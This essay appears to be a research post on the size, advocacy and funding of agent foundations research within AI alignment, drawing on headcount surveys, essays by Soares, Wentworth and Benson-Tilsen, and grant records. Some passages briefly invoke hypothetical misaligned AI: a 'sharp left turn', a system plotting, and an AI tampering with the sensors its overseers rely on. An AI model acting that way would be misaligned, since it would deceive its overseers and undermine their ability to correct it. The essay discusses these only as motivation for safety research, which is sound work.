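They are more useful for checking McAleese's smaller entries. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gave Altair's group 2 FTEs, while McAleese gave it 5. The review also listed five people in the group, so McAleese may have counted part-time researchers as full-time. McAleese's starting date of 2022 is doubtful too. In a comment under the review, Altair wrote that he was calling the group Dovetail but that the name was not yet public. He had been doing related research before that, but he probably did not have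 a group of five full-time people in 2022. If the group had 2 FTEs in 2025, McAleese's total for agent foundations that year would be 5 rather than 8. The 2023 peak of 18 would also be lower, perhaps by as much, so the size of the fall would not change much.

The names in Arb Research's 2025 review, however, suggest that McAleese's 8 is too low as a count of people who were still active. The review lists eight people under agent foundations. Adding those listed under tiling agents, natural abstractions and Kosoy's agenda brings the total to 15 different people, including Demski, Wentworth and several others who worked at none of McAleese's three surviving agent foundations organisations. Even this list is incomplete, since it leaves out Garrabrant, although the review includes one of his recent papers. The 15 people don't amount to 15 FTEs, because some of them have other jobs or projects.

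Agent foundations remains much smaller than the rest of the field. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on improving language models by adjusting their output, with much of this work done by the teams at AI companies that refine models after their initial training. Many people would not call all of that safety research, and McAleese evidently did not, since he counts only 604 FTEs in the whole field. Twenty or thirty theorists would be a small minority under either definition. Leech introduced his theory section in 2023 by remarking that theory "used to be all we could do".

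Theory can also lose researchers when their agenda becomes empirical, which a count of organisations doesn't show. Shard theory is an account of how training might build a system's values out of many separate influences on its decisions. Leech listed it under theory in 2023, with 4 FTEs. A year later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* kept it in the theory section but described it as "more of an empirical ML agenda". Researchers who started with a theoretical question had found experiments to run, and some of the most promising theorists may have left theory this way without losing a job or being counted. Arb Research concedes that its review mostly captures problems on which people can already write papers, so it probably also misses some theorists who are still working out what their question is.

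### Which kind of shrinking happened

The claim that agent foundations' share of the field shrank is the best supported of the three. It holds whether or not MIRI's former researchers kept working, and correcting the early totals makes the decline steeper. The share began to fall well before the team closed, while the number of people was still rising in McAleese's data. Most of the decline had happened by 2023, so MIRI's decision in 2024 cannot explain it. Any explanation must cover why so few of the several hundred people who entered technical AI safety in those years chose agent foundations.

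At the field's 2025 size, agent foundations would need about 13 more FTEs to return to its 2023 share of the field, and more than 40 to return to its 2020 share. If the rest of the field grew by another 21 per cent in the following year, the first figure would rise to about 18. The agent foundations team at Resolution, which took on much of MIRI's former group in 2026, would have to be far larger than MIRI's was to make up the difference.

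It is harder to say whether fewer people do the work. Full-time research on agent foundations almost certainly fell between 2023 and 2025, since the largest employer stopped paying for it. The size of the fall depends on how the others supported themselves, which neither count covers. There may have been no fall compared with 2020. The 2026 hires are hard to interpret for the same reason. In a count like McAleese's, four new FTEs would bring the field back to its 2020 level and ten to its 2023 level. But this method exaggerates the recovery as well as the decline. It would count a researcher who worked alone for two years and then joined Resolution as one person lost and one gained, when what changed was that person's income and perhaps the hours available for research.

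Agent foundations had more organisations in 2025 than in 2020, and Resolution brings the number back to its 2023 level of four if the other three are still active. But the number of organisations is not a very good measure of the field's size, because until 2024 MIRI employed more people than the other three together. When MIRI closed its team, the field lost one of its four organisations and more than half of its paid positions.

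## What the calls for more theory asked for

Between 2022 and 2026, several well-known alignment researchers urged newcomers, for much the same reasons, to work on the problems they thought hardest and most neglected. Few offered newcomers money, a job or supervision, and at least one had little hope for agent foundations itself.

### From Soares to Wentworth

Soares made the fullest case in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), written while he was still MIRI's executive director. He predicted that AI systems would at some point begin to work well in areas far beyond their training, which he called a "sharp left turn". Something similar happened when humans, unlike chimpanzees, began to reshape the world. Soares expected a system's abilities to carry over to the new areas but its alignment to fail there. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, for instance, but humans invented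 birth control.

Soares then went through the field's research plans in *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*. For each plan, he asked whether it would help with the sharp left turn if it worked as its supporters hoped. He wrote most of the survey as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and apologised in advance for getting their views wrong.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues, for example, were interested in training AI systems to be truthful, which might let people ask a system whether it was plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knew how to keep a highly capable system directed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible. Diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice, whereas truthfulness depends on the operators' state of mind and on what counts as manipulating them. Relying on truthful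 AI therefore means assuming that this problem has been solved for a harder goal than making diamond.

Soares counted at least nine approaches that assumed the problem away or tried to get around it, and two more that might make systems slightly safer if somebody else solved it. He counted only about four that tried to solve part of it. Three of these had MIRI's support, including Kosoy's and Garrabrant's work, and the fourth was Wentworth's research on natural abstractions. Soares added very ambitious interpretability as a possible fifth.

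He worried that most of the people then entering the field were choosing research that he thought had little bearing on the hard part, and he summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed". He wanted many more attempts, and did not ask newcomers to join a particular programme. He wrote that he would start to feel hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated agendas, even if he doubted every one of them.

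The survey was also discouraging. Soares estimated that at the pace of the previous decade, work like Kosoy's and Garrabrant's would need a century to produce enough understanding to align a mind. He thought early breakthroughs might shorten this, or that one person might succeed if fifty were trying instead of three to six, but he did not expect there to be time. MIRI gave much the same reason when it ended its agent foundations team two years later. Soares wrote in a footnote that MIRI funded, or had offered to fund, almost everyone doing new and substantial work on the problem. This was the only call that came with an offer of money, and the offer was for people who had already shown what they could do.

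In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, a shorter appeal from July 2022, Wentworth wrote that the most important advice for the next people to join the field was probably to "tackle the Hamming problems". The term comes from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they were working on something else. Wentworth expected that most people who were not already convinced would have to learn this the hard way, as he had.

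Not everyone who complained that too few people worked on alignment wanted more theory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), doubted that basic research would help in time. He compared interpretability to trying to make a nuclear reactor safe by doing particle physics two hours before someone switches it on. Agent foundations, unlike interpretability, doesn't examine real models, so it probably seemed no more practical to him.

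By December 2024, Wentworth had lost hope that the field would correct itself. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), his postmortem, opens with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth uses "streetlighting" to mean choosing research problems because they are easy to work on, whether or not they matter most, and he claimed that the large majority of AI safety researchers and activists do it. He did not argue for this claim because a proper argument, he wrote, would take hundreds of pages, and he referred readers to his earlier posts and Soares's survey instead. He also told the researchers he was criticising that the post was not for them.

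He blamed streetlighting partly on selection, since people who choose easy problems have results to show and so stay in the field. He called the other cause "flinching away". He imagines a newcomer, Carol, working on how to make an AI system reveal what it knows. She notices that somebody or something could tamper with the sensors people use to check on the system. In extreme cases nobody could detect the failure, so nobody could correct it by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and goes back to something easier. The people around her treat the easier work as useful, so she never has to ask whether it is.

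Wentworth thought arguing with Carol was pointless because she would always find another justification, and he wanted different people instead. He believed that most recruits came through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and that they were ordinary science and engineering undergraduates from ordinary universities. People familiar with the MATS training programme disputed this. He thought the hard problems needed someone at roughly the level of a "physics postdoc".

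He did not mean that recruits needed the qualification, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. In the discussion that followed, he said he was thinking less about raw intelligence than about knowing a lot of applied mathematics, which lets someone see that an alignment problem resembles a familiar one and borrow the tools. He had tried to train people instead, and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study. He also wanted the recruits to form a community, mostly separate from the existing field, whose members would encourage each other to work on the hard problems. His example was ILIAD, a theory conference where most participants saw ways to approach these problems.

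This was advice for people who recruit and organise researchers more than for newcomers. Wentworth did not say who should pay the physicists.

### Advice that warns people off

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, had worked on the hard part of alignment for about ten years when he wrote *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025). He tells his readers, "I don't especially think you should try to do that." He thinks it is more important to stop research that makes AI more capable, and he considers increasing human intelligence a better investment than alignment research. He says those who go ahead anyway can expect less funding and mentorship and fewer jobs and collaborators, because outsiders find it hard to judge work on the most important problems. He adds that the guide is not for people who mainly want a job.

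For everyone else, he mostly gives advice on how to think. He says they should work out which of their beliefs they have taken from other people, and begin to doubt them. They should treat what a concept is, or what goodness is, as open questions. He recommends inventing complete designs for a safe AI and finding out why each one must fail, and he thinks beginners should do this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He suggests reading some of Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing and not much more, because nobody has managed to write down a list of the right problems.

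Benson-Tilsen is not very hopeful about agent foundations. He warned that people who talk only about "nice, empirical, mathematical things" will also end up under the streetlight. In the comments, he compared alignment to reaching the moon starting with ancient Greek technology. In this analogy, most leading alignment research is like making better naked-eye sketches of the moon, and some interpretability is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes. He compared most agent foundations to "mathematicians screwing around", which would eventually produce calculus and so help people reach the moon, but would take a very long time. He imagined some other approach that could solve alignment within fifty years, but he did not know what it was, and as far as he knew, nobody else did. Someone who followed his advice might therefore never do any agent foundations.

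One enthusiastic reader asked how an outsider was supposed to start. If outsiders cannot easily judge the work, they will also struggle to tell who would be good at it. Someone with talent for it might have to rise through ordinary technical AI research before anyone noticed them, which would put off experienced people from other fields. In the discussion of *Abstract advice*, Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a big problem, but said he did not know what to do about it and was not working on it.

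He had suggested to about ten people that they take some other job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch. This may have worked for him and another researcher, who both ended up at MIRI, but he did not know whether it had worked for anyone else. He suspected that people who take a job in technical AI safety usually adopt their employer's opinions instead. He thought the obvious way to test someone's ability was to pay them to investigate afresh for one to four years, but he admitted that this would be expensive for everyone involved and that he had no such money to offer.

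In June 2026, two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment published *PSA* (2026), whose full title states that almost nobody is directly working on "superintelligent alignment". They listed the Alignment Research Center, a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals as exceptions. They wrote that they only wanted to correct the common belief that a large part of the safety community works on the problem, and were not necessarily saying that the small number was bad, so *PSA* was not really a call for more theory. They conceded that their original title had been needlessly provocative.

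### The argument and its critics

People calling for more theory start from the claim that methods that work on today's AI systems will fail on much more capable ones. In his survey, Soares imagined an objection from a critic with views like those of the researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. The critic says that evolution involved no deliberate effort to make humans care about spreading their genes, so a little cleverness during training might be enough to avoid the same result in AI. Soares answered that he had considered many clever ideas of this sort and expected them to fail.

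A commenter on *PSA* disagreed with him on firmer grounds. The commenter expected many techniques for supervising and understanding current models to stay important as systems improved, and had considered the standard counterarguments at length without being persuaded. Yet the commenter also thought that machine learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists all underrated foundational work, which could serve as insurance because other methods might break down if AI progress became very fast.

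Those calling for more theory also believe that nobody can safely discover the failure by trial. Soares did not expect researchers to get much more warning than they already had. Another commenter on *PSA* argued that experiments on aligning a superintelligence require building one, which would kill everyone. This person wrote that working out the theory without being able to test it is very hard and probably won't succeed, but is still the better choice. Someone replied that experiments on weaker systems might teach people how to align stronger ones. If governments can delay superintelligence only for a limited time, this may be the only realistic way to learn.

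If trial and error is too dangerous, understanding has to come first. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Soares distinguished research that many people can do at once from research that has to proceed one step at a time. Many people can observe the behaviour of current models in parallel, but a good theory may have to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of it. This is a reason to start theory early, but it weakens the case for recruiting, because extra people can do little to speed up steps that depend on one another. Soares's hope for fifty people makes most sense if they try different ideas and one of them gets lucky.

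The discussion of *PSA* turned into an argument about whether theory ever comes first. One commenter claimed that researchers had built every major branch of science since the 18th century by trial and error, with only a narrow understanding to guide them. Another offered general relativity as a counterexample. Einstein proposed its central principle in 1907 and published his equations in 1915, but physicists did not detect the gravitational waves he predicted until 2015. One commenter gave the example of stealth aircraft, saying that calculating the right shape made them a thousand to ten thousand times less visible to radar, while special materials contributed only a factor of about ten. This commenter thought that engineers could have built stealth aircraft and the atomic bomb with very little experimentation, at ten to a hundred times the cost, but not by trial and error alone.

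The first commenter replied that general relativity is famous as an exception. Nuclear physicists had to measure how often different reactions occur because they could not derive this from basic principles. The examples show that theory can sometimes come before experiment, but the engineers who designed stealth aircraft already had a good theory of how radar waves scatter, and Einstein could build on earlier physics that had passed many tests. Agent foundations is still looking for its basic definitions, so it has further to go before calculation can replace experiment.

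Another objection was that developers had built today's language models without a theory of intelligence, and might align them without one too. The person who raised it thought theoretical alignment was "in a slump" because it was hard to see how it applied to these models. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied in the discussion of *PSA* that many theorists had long expected something like this. He quoted his own writing from ten years earlier, when he already thought that AI with human abilities might need no new ideas about how intelligence works. His centre's theory is meant for language models, so their success does not make it irrelevant. This defence does not cover agent foundations research that starts from idealised agents.

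Ngo, whose views Soares had caricatured in 2022, was defending agent foundations by 2026. In the discussion of his retrospective *What just happened?* (2026), one reader doubted that intelligence was simple enough for a theory like those of physics, and thought studying human intelligence would be more useful. Ngo answered that before Newton, few people would have believed that an equation as simple as F = ma could explain so much. He argued that a really messy subject looks much like one that nobody understands yet to the people studying it, though he conceded that some fields have stayed messy. His argument is a good reason not to rule out a theory of agency, but it gives no reason to expect one soon.

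In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Ngo also argued that the alternative, "pragmatic" alignment research, had helped the three leading AI companies push towards more powerful systems in the name of safety. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, saw a tension here, because agent foundations would presumably also help people build more capable AI if it led to real scientific understanding. Ngo had some intuitions about why it would help alignment more than capabilities, but he admitted that his explanation had a deep gap.

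Finally, people calling for more theory claim that too few researchers are looking for this understanding. The commenter who saw theory as insurance estimated that "a few hundred" people do direct alignment work, which is far more than almost nobody. The disagreement is mostly about which work to count, because this figure includes people who work on existing models. By any definition, very few people study what agents are.

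Cotton-Barratt agreed with Soares that the field would be healthier if more people aimed at the central problems. But he could not see the hard part clearly, and he feared that if he worked on it too early, he would later decide he had missed the point. He preferred to work on related questions where he could make progress, returning to the central ones from time to time. He compared this to the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck's "rising sea" approach of building up the general theory around a problem until it can be solved. Soares could reasonably answer that if everybody waits, nobody will develop that theory. Still, Cotton-Barratt's reply points to a gap in the calls for more theory, which give reasons the work matters but much less guidance on what one more person could do.

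### How theorists responded

Even people who already did theory disagreed about Wentworth's postmortem. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organise ILIAD, was flattered by the praise for the conference but uneasy that Wentworth had brought it into what Gietelink Oldenziel called a culture war. He shared some of Wentworth's concerns, but thought blanket dismissals of mainstream alignment research were silly. He was excited by sparse autoencoders, a method for finding recognisable concepts inside a trained model, and thought research on supervising AI through debate was vitally important. He also thought demonstrations of alarming behaviour were probably more useful for influencing policy than long essays on theory.

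Oldenziel believed that mathematical research on alignment was neglected, tractable and important. He also accepted that it might come too late or never work, and that more ordinary methods might succeed. He worried that insulting other researchers would make it harder to win support for agent foundations. He passed on a comment from another researcher, Adam Shai, that people who reject the mainstream should show why it is wrong or do better themselves. Shai warned them against settling into the role of outsiders who talk about interesting ideas but make no real progress.

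One person replied by asking what critics should do if they had explained the fatal flaws in popular approaches to tens or hundreds of newcomers and almost none had listened. The question is fair, but a harsher explanation seems unlikely to persuade people who ignored the polite ones.

Kosoy liked the postmortem more, though she had some misgivings about its tone. She thought Wentworth had overlooked MIRI's role. MIRI had created the agent foundations agenda, so when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that all such approaches were doomed. Its pessimism also discouraged people. If MIRI was right, everyone was doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it was wrong and work on something else. Soares's and Benson-Tilsen's calls have the same problem, because both tell newcomers that the work is vital but that they do not expect it to succeed in time.

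One LessWrong reader who later reviewed *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that 80 per cent of it was someone who likes physics-style research complaining about people with different tastes. They thought much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a sensible preference for tractable problems. Another reviewer found the post insightful but disliked the idea that researchers must confront the central problem directly, because people with good research taste could also do great work by following their curiosity. If so, someone who takes up agent foundations because the mathematics is interesting may be as useful as someone who does so out of duty.

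Some theorists did not want to recruit on these terms. A researcher who came up with the main result on programs that cooperate by reading each other's source code commented on *What just happened?* that agent foundations was "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy. The researcher saw little connection to the AI systems that companies are now developing, and left it to others to decide whether the field deserved money.

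Another theorist thought that people calling for more theory had overlooked existing work. Commenting on Soares's survey, this theorist claimed to have designed an agent that provably would not try to kill everyone if a certain setting was high enough, and that would still eventually match human intelligence. The design was impractical, and the proof assumed that one of the agent's hypotheses about the world was exactly right. Even so, the theorist was baffled that almost nobody in the effective altruism community discussed it, and pointed out that Soares had not mentioned it either. If the claim is correct, a proof was not enough to get the attention of people asking for more theory.

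### What a newcomer could take up

Wentworth's postmortem reached some of the people he wanted. A doctoral student in physics who studied field theory wrote that they seemed to fit his description, and would happily work as an underpaid assistant to someone with grand theoretical ambitions while learning the subject. The only route they knew of was MATS, which they feared would lead to streetlighting. Other readers suggested a fellowship at the PIBBSS research programme, or talking to other physicists and avoiding the existing field's influence. They disagreed about whether MATS would help the student or use up their energy and hope. Another commenter, who had a doctorate in string field theory from Cambridge, invited readers to fund them.

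Both were ready to start, but the post offered neither of them a position. Most of the other calls also argued for more theory without offering positions. MIRI's money was the exception, but Soares did not promise any of it to beginners.

| Call | What it asked for | What it offered a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Soares, survey of plans (2022) | Many more independent attempts at the hard problem | An argument; MIRI's money was for researchers with a record |
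| Wentworth, *Principles* (2022) | Work on the most important problems first | Advice on choosing and doing research |
| Wentworth, *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) | Recruits at "physics postdoc" level and a separate community | A conference as a model; no paid position |
| Benson-Tilsen, *Abstract advice* (2025) | Fresh thinking from those willing to pay the price | Advice, and a warning to expect less money and mentorship |
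| *PSA* (2026) | Nothing; a statement of fact | A short list of who does the work |

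## Who paid for theory, and on what terms

Theorists outside universities and companies lived on a salary from a research nonprofit, a grant from a fund, or small donations from readers. Agent foundations had more money than the size of the field suggests, and MIRI still had plenty when it ended its agent foundations team. But most of the recorded money came from a few donors, who gave mainly to people with a track record. A researcher who lost a salary could wait a long time for a grant to replace it.

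### Salaries, grants and subscriptions

Salaried researchers had to do the least to stay funded, because managers raised the money and kept a reserve for bad years. In 2016, Soares told Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, that he would spend no extra time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would have paid for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. But salaries depended on MIRI's leaders as well as its donors, and the agent foundations team lost theirs while MIRI still had ample reserves.

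A grant usually covers a few months or a year. The applicant has to write a proposal, often find a charity that will receive the money, and wait for an answer. When the grant runs out, the researcher has to apply again or live on savings. Many such grants come from regranting funds, which pass donors' money on to applicants. One of these, the Long-Term Future Fund, was supporting Tamsin Leake when she founded Orthogonal, the group working on mathematical goals for AI. Leake wrote in *Orthogonal* that several researchers intended to join her full time, but that she could run a fellowship only if the group found "adequate funding".

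Researchers can seek donations from their readers without writing a proposal. To earn $120,000 a year, Demski would have needed 200 Patreon supporters at his original top level of $50 a month, but only 20 at the $500 level he added later. One supporter wrote under *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that they had chosen $50 partly because it was the highest level on offer, and guessed that the first $500 donor had done the same. Another commenter suggested a level of $10,000 a month. A third advised Demski to also apply on Manifund, a website where people seek money for projects, so that American donors could deduct their gifts from tax. Another donor wrote that they had learned a lot from his writing over the years. A newcomer with no readers could hardly raise money this way.

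### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy's main donor was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In September 2016, MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for a year's work on its agent foundations and machine learning agendas. The grant was MIRI's largest up to then, and MIRI hoped that the money, along with other donations, would help it double its research team again.

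Open Philanthropy published a less positive account of the same grant. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it because of "strong reservations" about the research. MIRI had selected five of its best recent results, all in agent foundations. Open Philanthropy sent the four written papers to its technical advisers, who included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and to eight outside academics. One of its programme officers also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

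The reviewers found most of MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper about a proof-checking system that reasons about itself. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the work with its researchers.

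Most of the advisers also did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. The advisers largely agreed that the solutions were especially unlikely to help if developers used deep learning to build transformative AI within 20 years. Eight years later, MIRI's leaders also gave lack of time as a reason for ending the team. However, Open Philanthropy called its judgment of the work's relevance particularly tentative, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

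It gave the $500,000 partly because it might be wrong about the research and because few other people were working on the problem. It also wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early and to compensate MIRI's senior staff for their time on the review. But it warned that in two or three years it would be unlikely to keep renewing its support without a stronger case for the research.

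The stronger case came sooner than expected. No outside academic had seen the fifth result in the 2016 review, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. In 2017 a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation reviewed it very positively. Open Philanthropy had never before found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It then granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*). Most of the advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now thought the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It also worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI, because it had made other grants in the field.

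In February 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. In 2020 it awarded $7,703,750 over two years, MIRI's largest grant yet. Open Philanthropy still saw much the same arguments for and against supporting MIRI, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant would cover about 60 per cent of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. MIRI also received $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, and wrote that it was in "an unexpectedly good position" to expand its research team.

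The four Open Philanthropy grants add up to about $14.6 million, but nobody outside MIRI can tell how much of this paid for agent foundations. The last three were for general support, so MIRI could also spend them on its engineering projects. The grants show that MIRI did not need to convince its biggest funder that the research was good. By the end of 2020, when Soares reported that the engineering projects had largely failed, MIRI had more money than it had planned for but was less sure than before how to spend it.

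In 2024 Good Ventures dropped several causes that together made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving, and by default it stopped expanding into new ones. Open Philanthropy said it would set a higher bar for grants that might take up the donors' limited attention, and warned that relying so heavily on one funder was risky for a field. People publicly named wild animal welfare and research on whether digital minds matter morally among the dropped causes, but not agent foundations. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to some of the excluded areas again. The policy may have discouraged unusual proposals, but there is no good evidence that it took money away from agent foundations.

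### Jaan Tallinn's grants to theorists

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid several of the best-known independent theorists through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and a parallel programme called Lightspeed Grants. SFF appoints a panel of recommenders for each round. Each recommender estimates how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, then discusses the estimates with the others and revises them. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each recommender, and software converts the estimates into grant amounts. SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everybody mildly likes (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). This should help agent foundations, because experts disagree so much about it.

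The table lists the awards to people and groups recognisably working on agent foundations in three Survival and Flourishing Fund rounds. The fund described these rounds in 2023 and then in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Round | Recipient | Recommended or already paid |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | Orthogonal | $713,000 |
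| | James Payor | $266,000 |
| | Jha Agent Foundations Research | $100,400 |
| 2024 | Eisenstat Research Directions | $103,000 |
| 2025 | Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 |
| | John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| | AFFINE, two awards | $244,000 |
| | David Lorell | $230,000 |
| | James Payor | $210,000 |
| | CORAL | $140,000 |

Lorell works with Wentworth, and Payor is known for a lemma, similar to Löb's theorem, about cooperation between programs. Most of the sums include speculation grants, which SFF awards before a round ends. SFF normally deducts such a grant from the final recommendation, but if the grant exceeds the recommendation, the recipient keeps the full grant. Payor therefore received $210,000 in 2025, although the final recommendation was $202,000. Orthogonal's total combines a speculation grant of $275,000 with $438,000 from Lightspeed.

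These awards came to about 5 per cent of the money in the 2023 round, 0.5 per cent in 2024 and just under 5 per cent in 2025. Others might classify the projects differently, and a broader definition of theory that included the Alignment Research Center's $197,000 grant would raise the 2024 figure. Still, 5 per cent is a lot for a field that had about 1.3 per cent of the technical AI safety staff in McAleese's 2025 count, especially since SFF also funds policy work, biosecurity and journalism. SFF doesn't seem to have been biased against agent foundations, except perhaps in 2024, when MIRI's researchers needed new money.

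In the 2025 round, MIRI could collect $1,392,000 of its $1,607,000 award only if other donors gave the same amount. The theorists' awards had no matching requirement, but all of them went through charities. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, received the money for Wentworth and Lorell, and Ashgro received it for CORAL.

The grants were also irregular. Payor received a grant in 2023, none in 2024, and another in 2025. Orthogonal received none after 2023, and by 2025 Arb Research's review no longer had an entry for Orthogonal's agenda. The lists do not show who applied, and Payor may not have needed money in 2024, but researchers living on these grants could not count on one every year.

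The funds also depended on other funders. The Long-Term Future Fund received about $760,000 of Tallinn's money in the 2023 round, so theorists rejected by that fund and those rejected by SFF may have missed out on the same donor's money. Lightspeed had supplied most of the agent foundations money in the 2023 round, but one of its organisers later wrote that he had stopped working on it largely because Open Philanthropy cut funding for that side of his organisation.

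For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million and announce the results in the autumn. Applicants are guaranteed consideration only if they first win a speculation grant. A researcher who needs a salary in the spring might therefore have to persuade two groups of people and wait until November for the result.

### What MIRI's former researchers received

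The team needed a new home at short notice in June 2024. Supporters set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, which applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. One of its organisers wrote that AFFINE received only "relatively small amounts", that the group still had no institution, and that its members would probably keep applying for money separately.

Figures from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) support this account. SFF listed no award to AFFINE in 2024. Sam Eisenstat was the only former team member with an award in his own name, and all of it came from a specialised panel of three, with nothing from the six recommenders on the main panel. In 2025, more than a year after the team had lost its salaries, SFF listed $165,000 for AFFINE's technical research and $79,000 for a project on algorithm design. Together, these would pay two people $120,000 each for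 a year, before overheads.

Soares and Bourgon, who had led MIRI when it decided to let the team go, were two of the six main-panel recommenders in 2025. That panel recommended $43,000 for AFFINE out of the nearly $15 million it allocated. SFF published totals by panel, not by recommender, so the totals don't show whether Soares and Bourgon supported AFFINE, opposed it or stayed out of the decision. In such a small field, the researchers' former employers could help decide whether another funder paid them.

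Eisenstat received $593,000 that year, more than twice as much as AFFINE, with support from the main panel as well. MIRI was to receive half of the money on behalf of his programme, so it was willing to handle funds for a former member of the team even though it had decided against sponsoring the whole group. Neither Demski nor Garrabrant received an award in his own name in either round, though AFFINE may have applied on their behalf.

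AFFINE later ran a seminar for people new to the hard problems of alignment. The retrospective *AFFINE* says funding incentives push newcomers towards work that yields quick results. The organisers planned another seminar and a longer fellowship, and still hoped to create research organisations one day. In the meantime, according to Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, they were asking for money to find mentors, contact academics and write better funding pitches, whereas a salaried researcher at MIRI would not have had to fundraise.

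### Government money for theory

The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, is much larger and draws on government, charities and companies. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a contribution of $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, which brought the total to more than £27 million. Individual projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and may also get computing power and expert advice. At OpenAI's exchange rate, a £1 million grant would be worth more than five times AFFINE's two awards combined.

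The fund covers computational complexity theory, economic theory, game theory, cognitive science, information theory and cryptography. Some agent foundations work could fit under these headings. Kosoy studies what learning agents can achieve, and complexity theory deals with how much computation a task needs. How programs can cooperate by reading each other's source code is a problem in game theory. But much of agent foundations consists of projects that are still looking for the right definition, and applications for those would be harder to write.

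OpenAI also said it wanted to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working as AI systems improve, a reason that people calling for more theory would recognise. Its contribution let the fund support more of the proposals it had already vetted, but did not change how it chose them. OpenAI did not name any winners, and it remains unclear whether an agent foundations proposal has won an award. The fund therefore shows that a government will pay for theoretical alignment research, but not that it will pay for agent foundations.

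The fund may also have helped agent foundations through one of its staff. Alex Holness-Tofts led its strategy and operations and later co-founded Resolution, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. In 2026, a $160 million grant to Resolution gave much of MIRI's former team an employer again.

### Did good applicants go without?

The clearest refusal came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy decided not to give MIRI the larger grant because it did not think the research was good enough. MIRI already existed, wanted to hire and had told the funder which posts a larger budget would pay for. Open Philanthropy could have afforded four to six more theorists, and the sum was small by later standards. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the same grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, has given $36 million to Redwood Research, which mostly does experimental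 work on controlling AI systems.

Other applicants may have gone unfunded because money ran short. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists awards its recommenders would have supported if Tallinn had given more, and the fund published a similar list in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications to a small programme that funds all kinds of projects. Its organisers rejected some good ideas because they lacked the money or could not study the proposals closely enough. A theorist with an unfamiliar idea could easily have been rejected for either reason, though neither programme's figures are specific to theory.

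There is also good evidence that funders paid the theorists they found convincing. In 2017 a very favourable review helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give MIRI much more money, sooner than planned. In 2022 Soares wrote that MIRI had funded, or offered to fund, almost everyone doing new and substantial work on the hard problem. Wentworth, Lorell, Payor, Kosoy's group and Eisenstat all won awards in 2025. AFFINE's application was probably harder to support, because in mid-2024 the researchers had neither a leader nor a shared agenda. The recommenders may have preferred one person with a programme to a network for several people, but a single comparison is weak evidence for this.

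For established researchers, the main problem seems to have been unstable funding more than a complete lack of it. Demski spent months looking for support after nearly a decade of well-regarded work, which was probably enough to put off anyone who needed a steady income. It is harder to say how newcomers fared, because funders publish the names of the people they support but not of those they reject, and people who give up on theory before applying leave no record.

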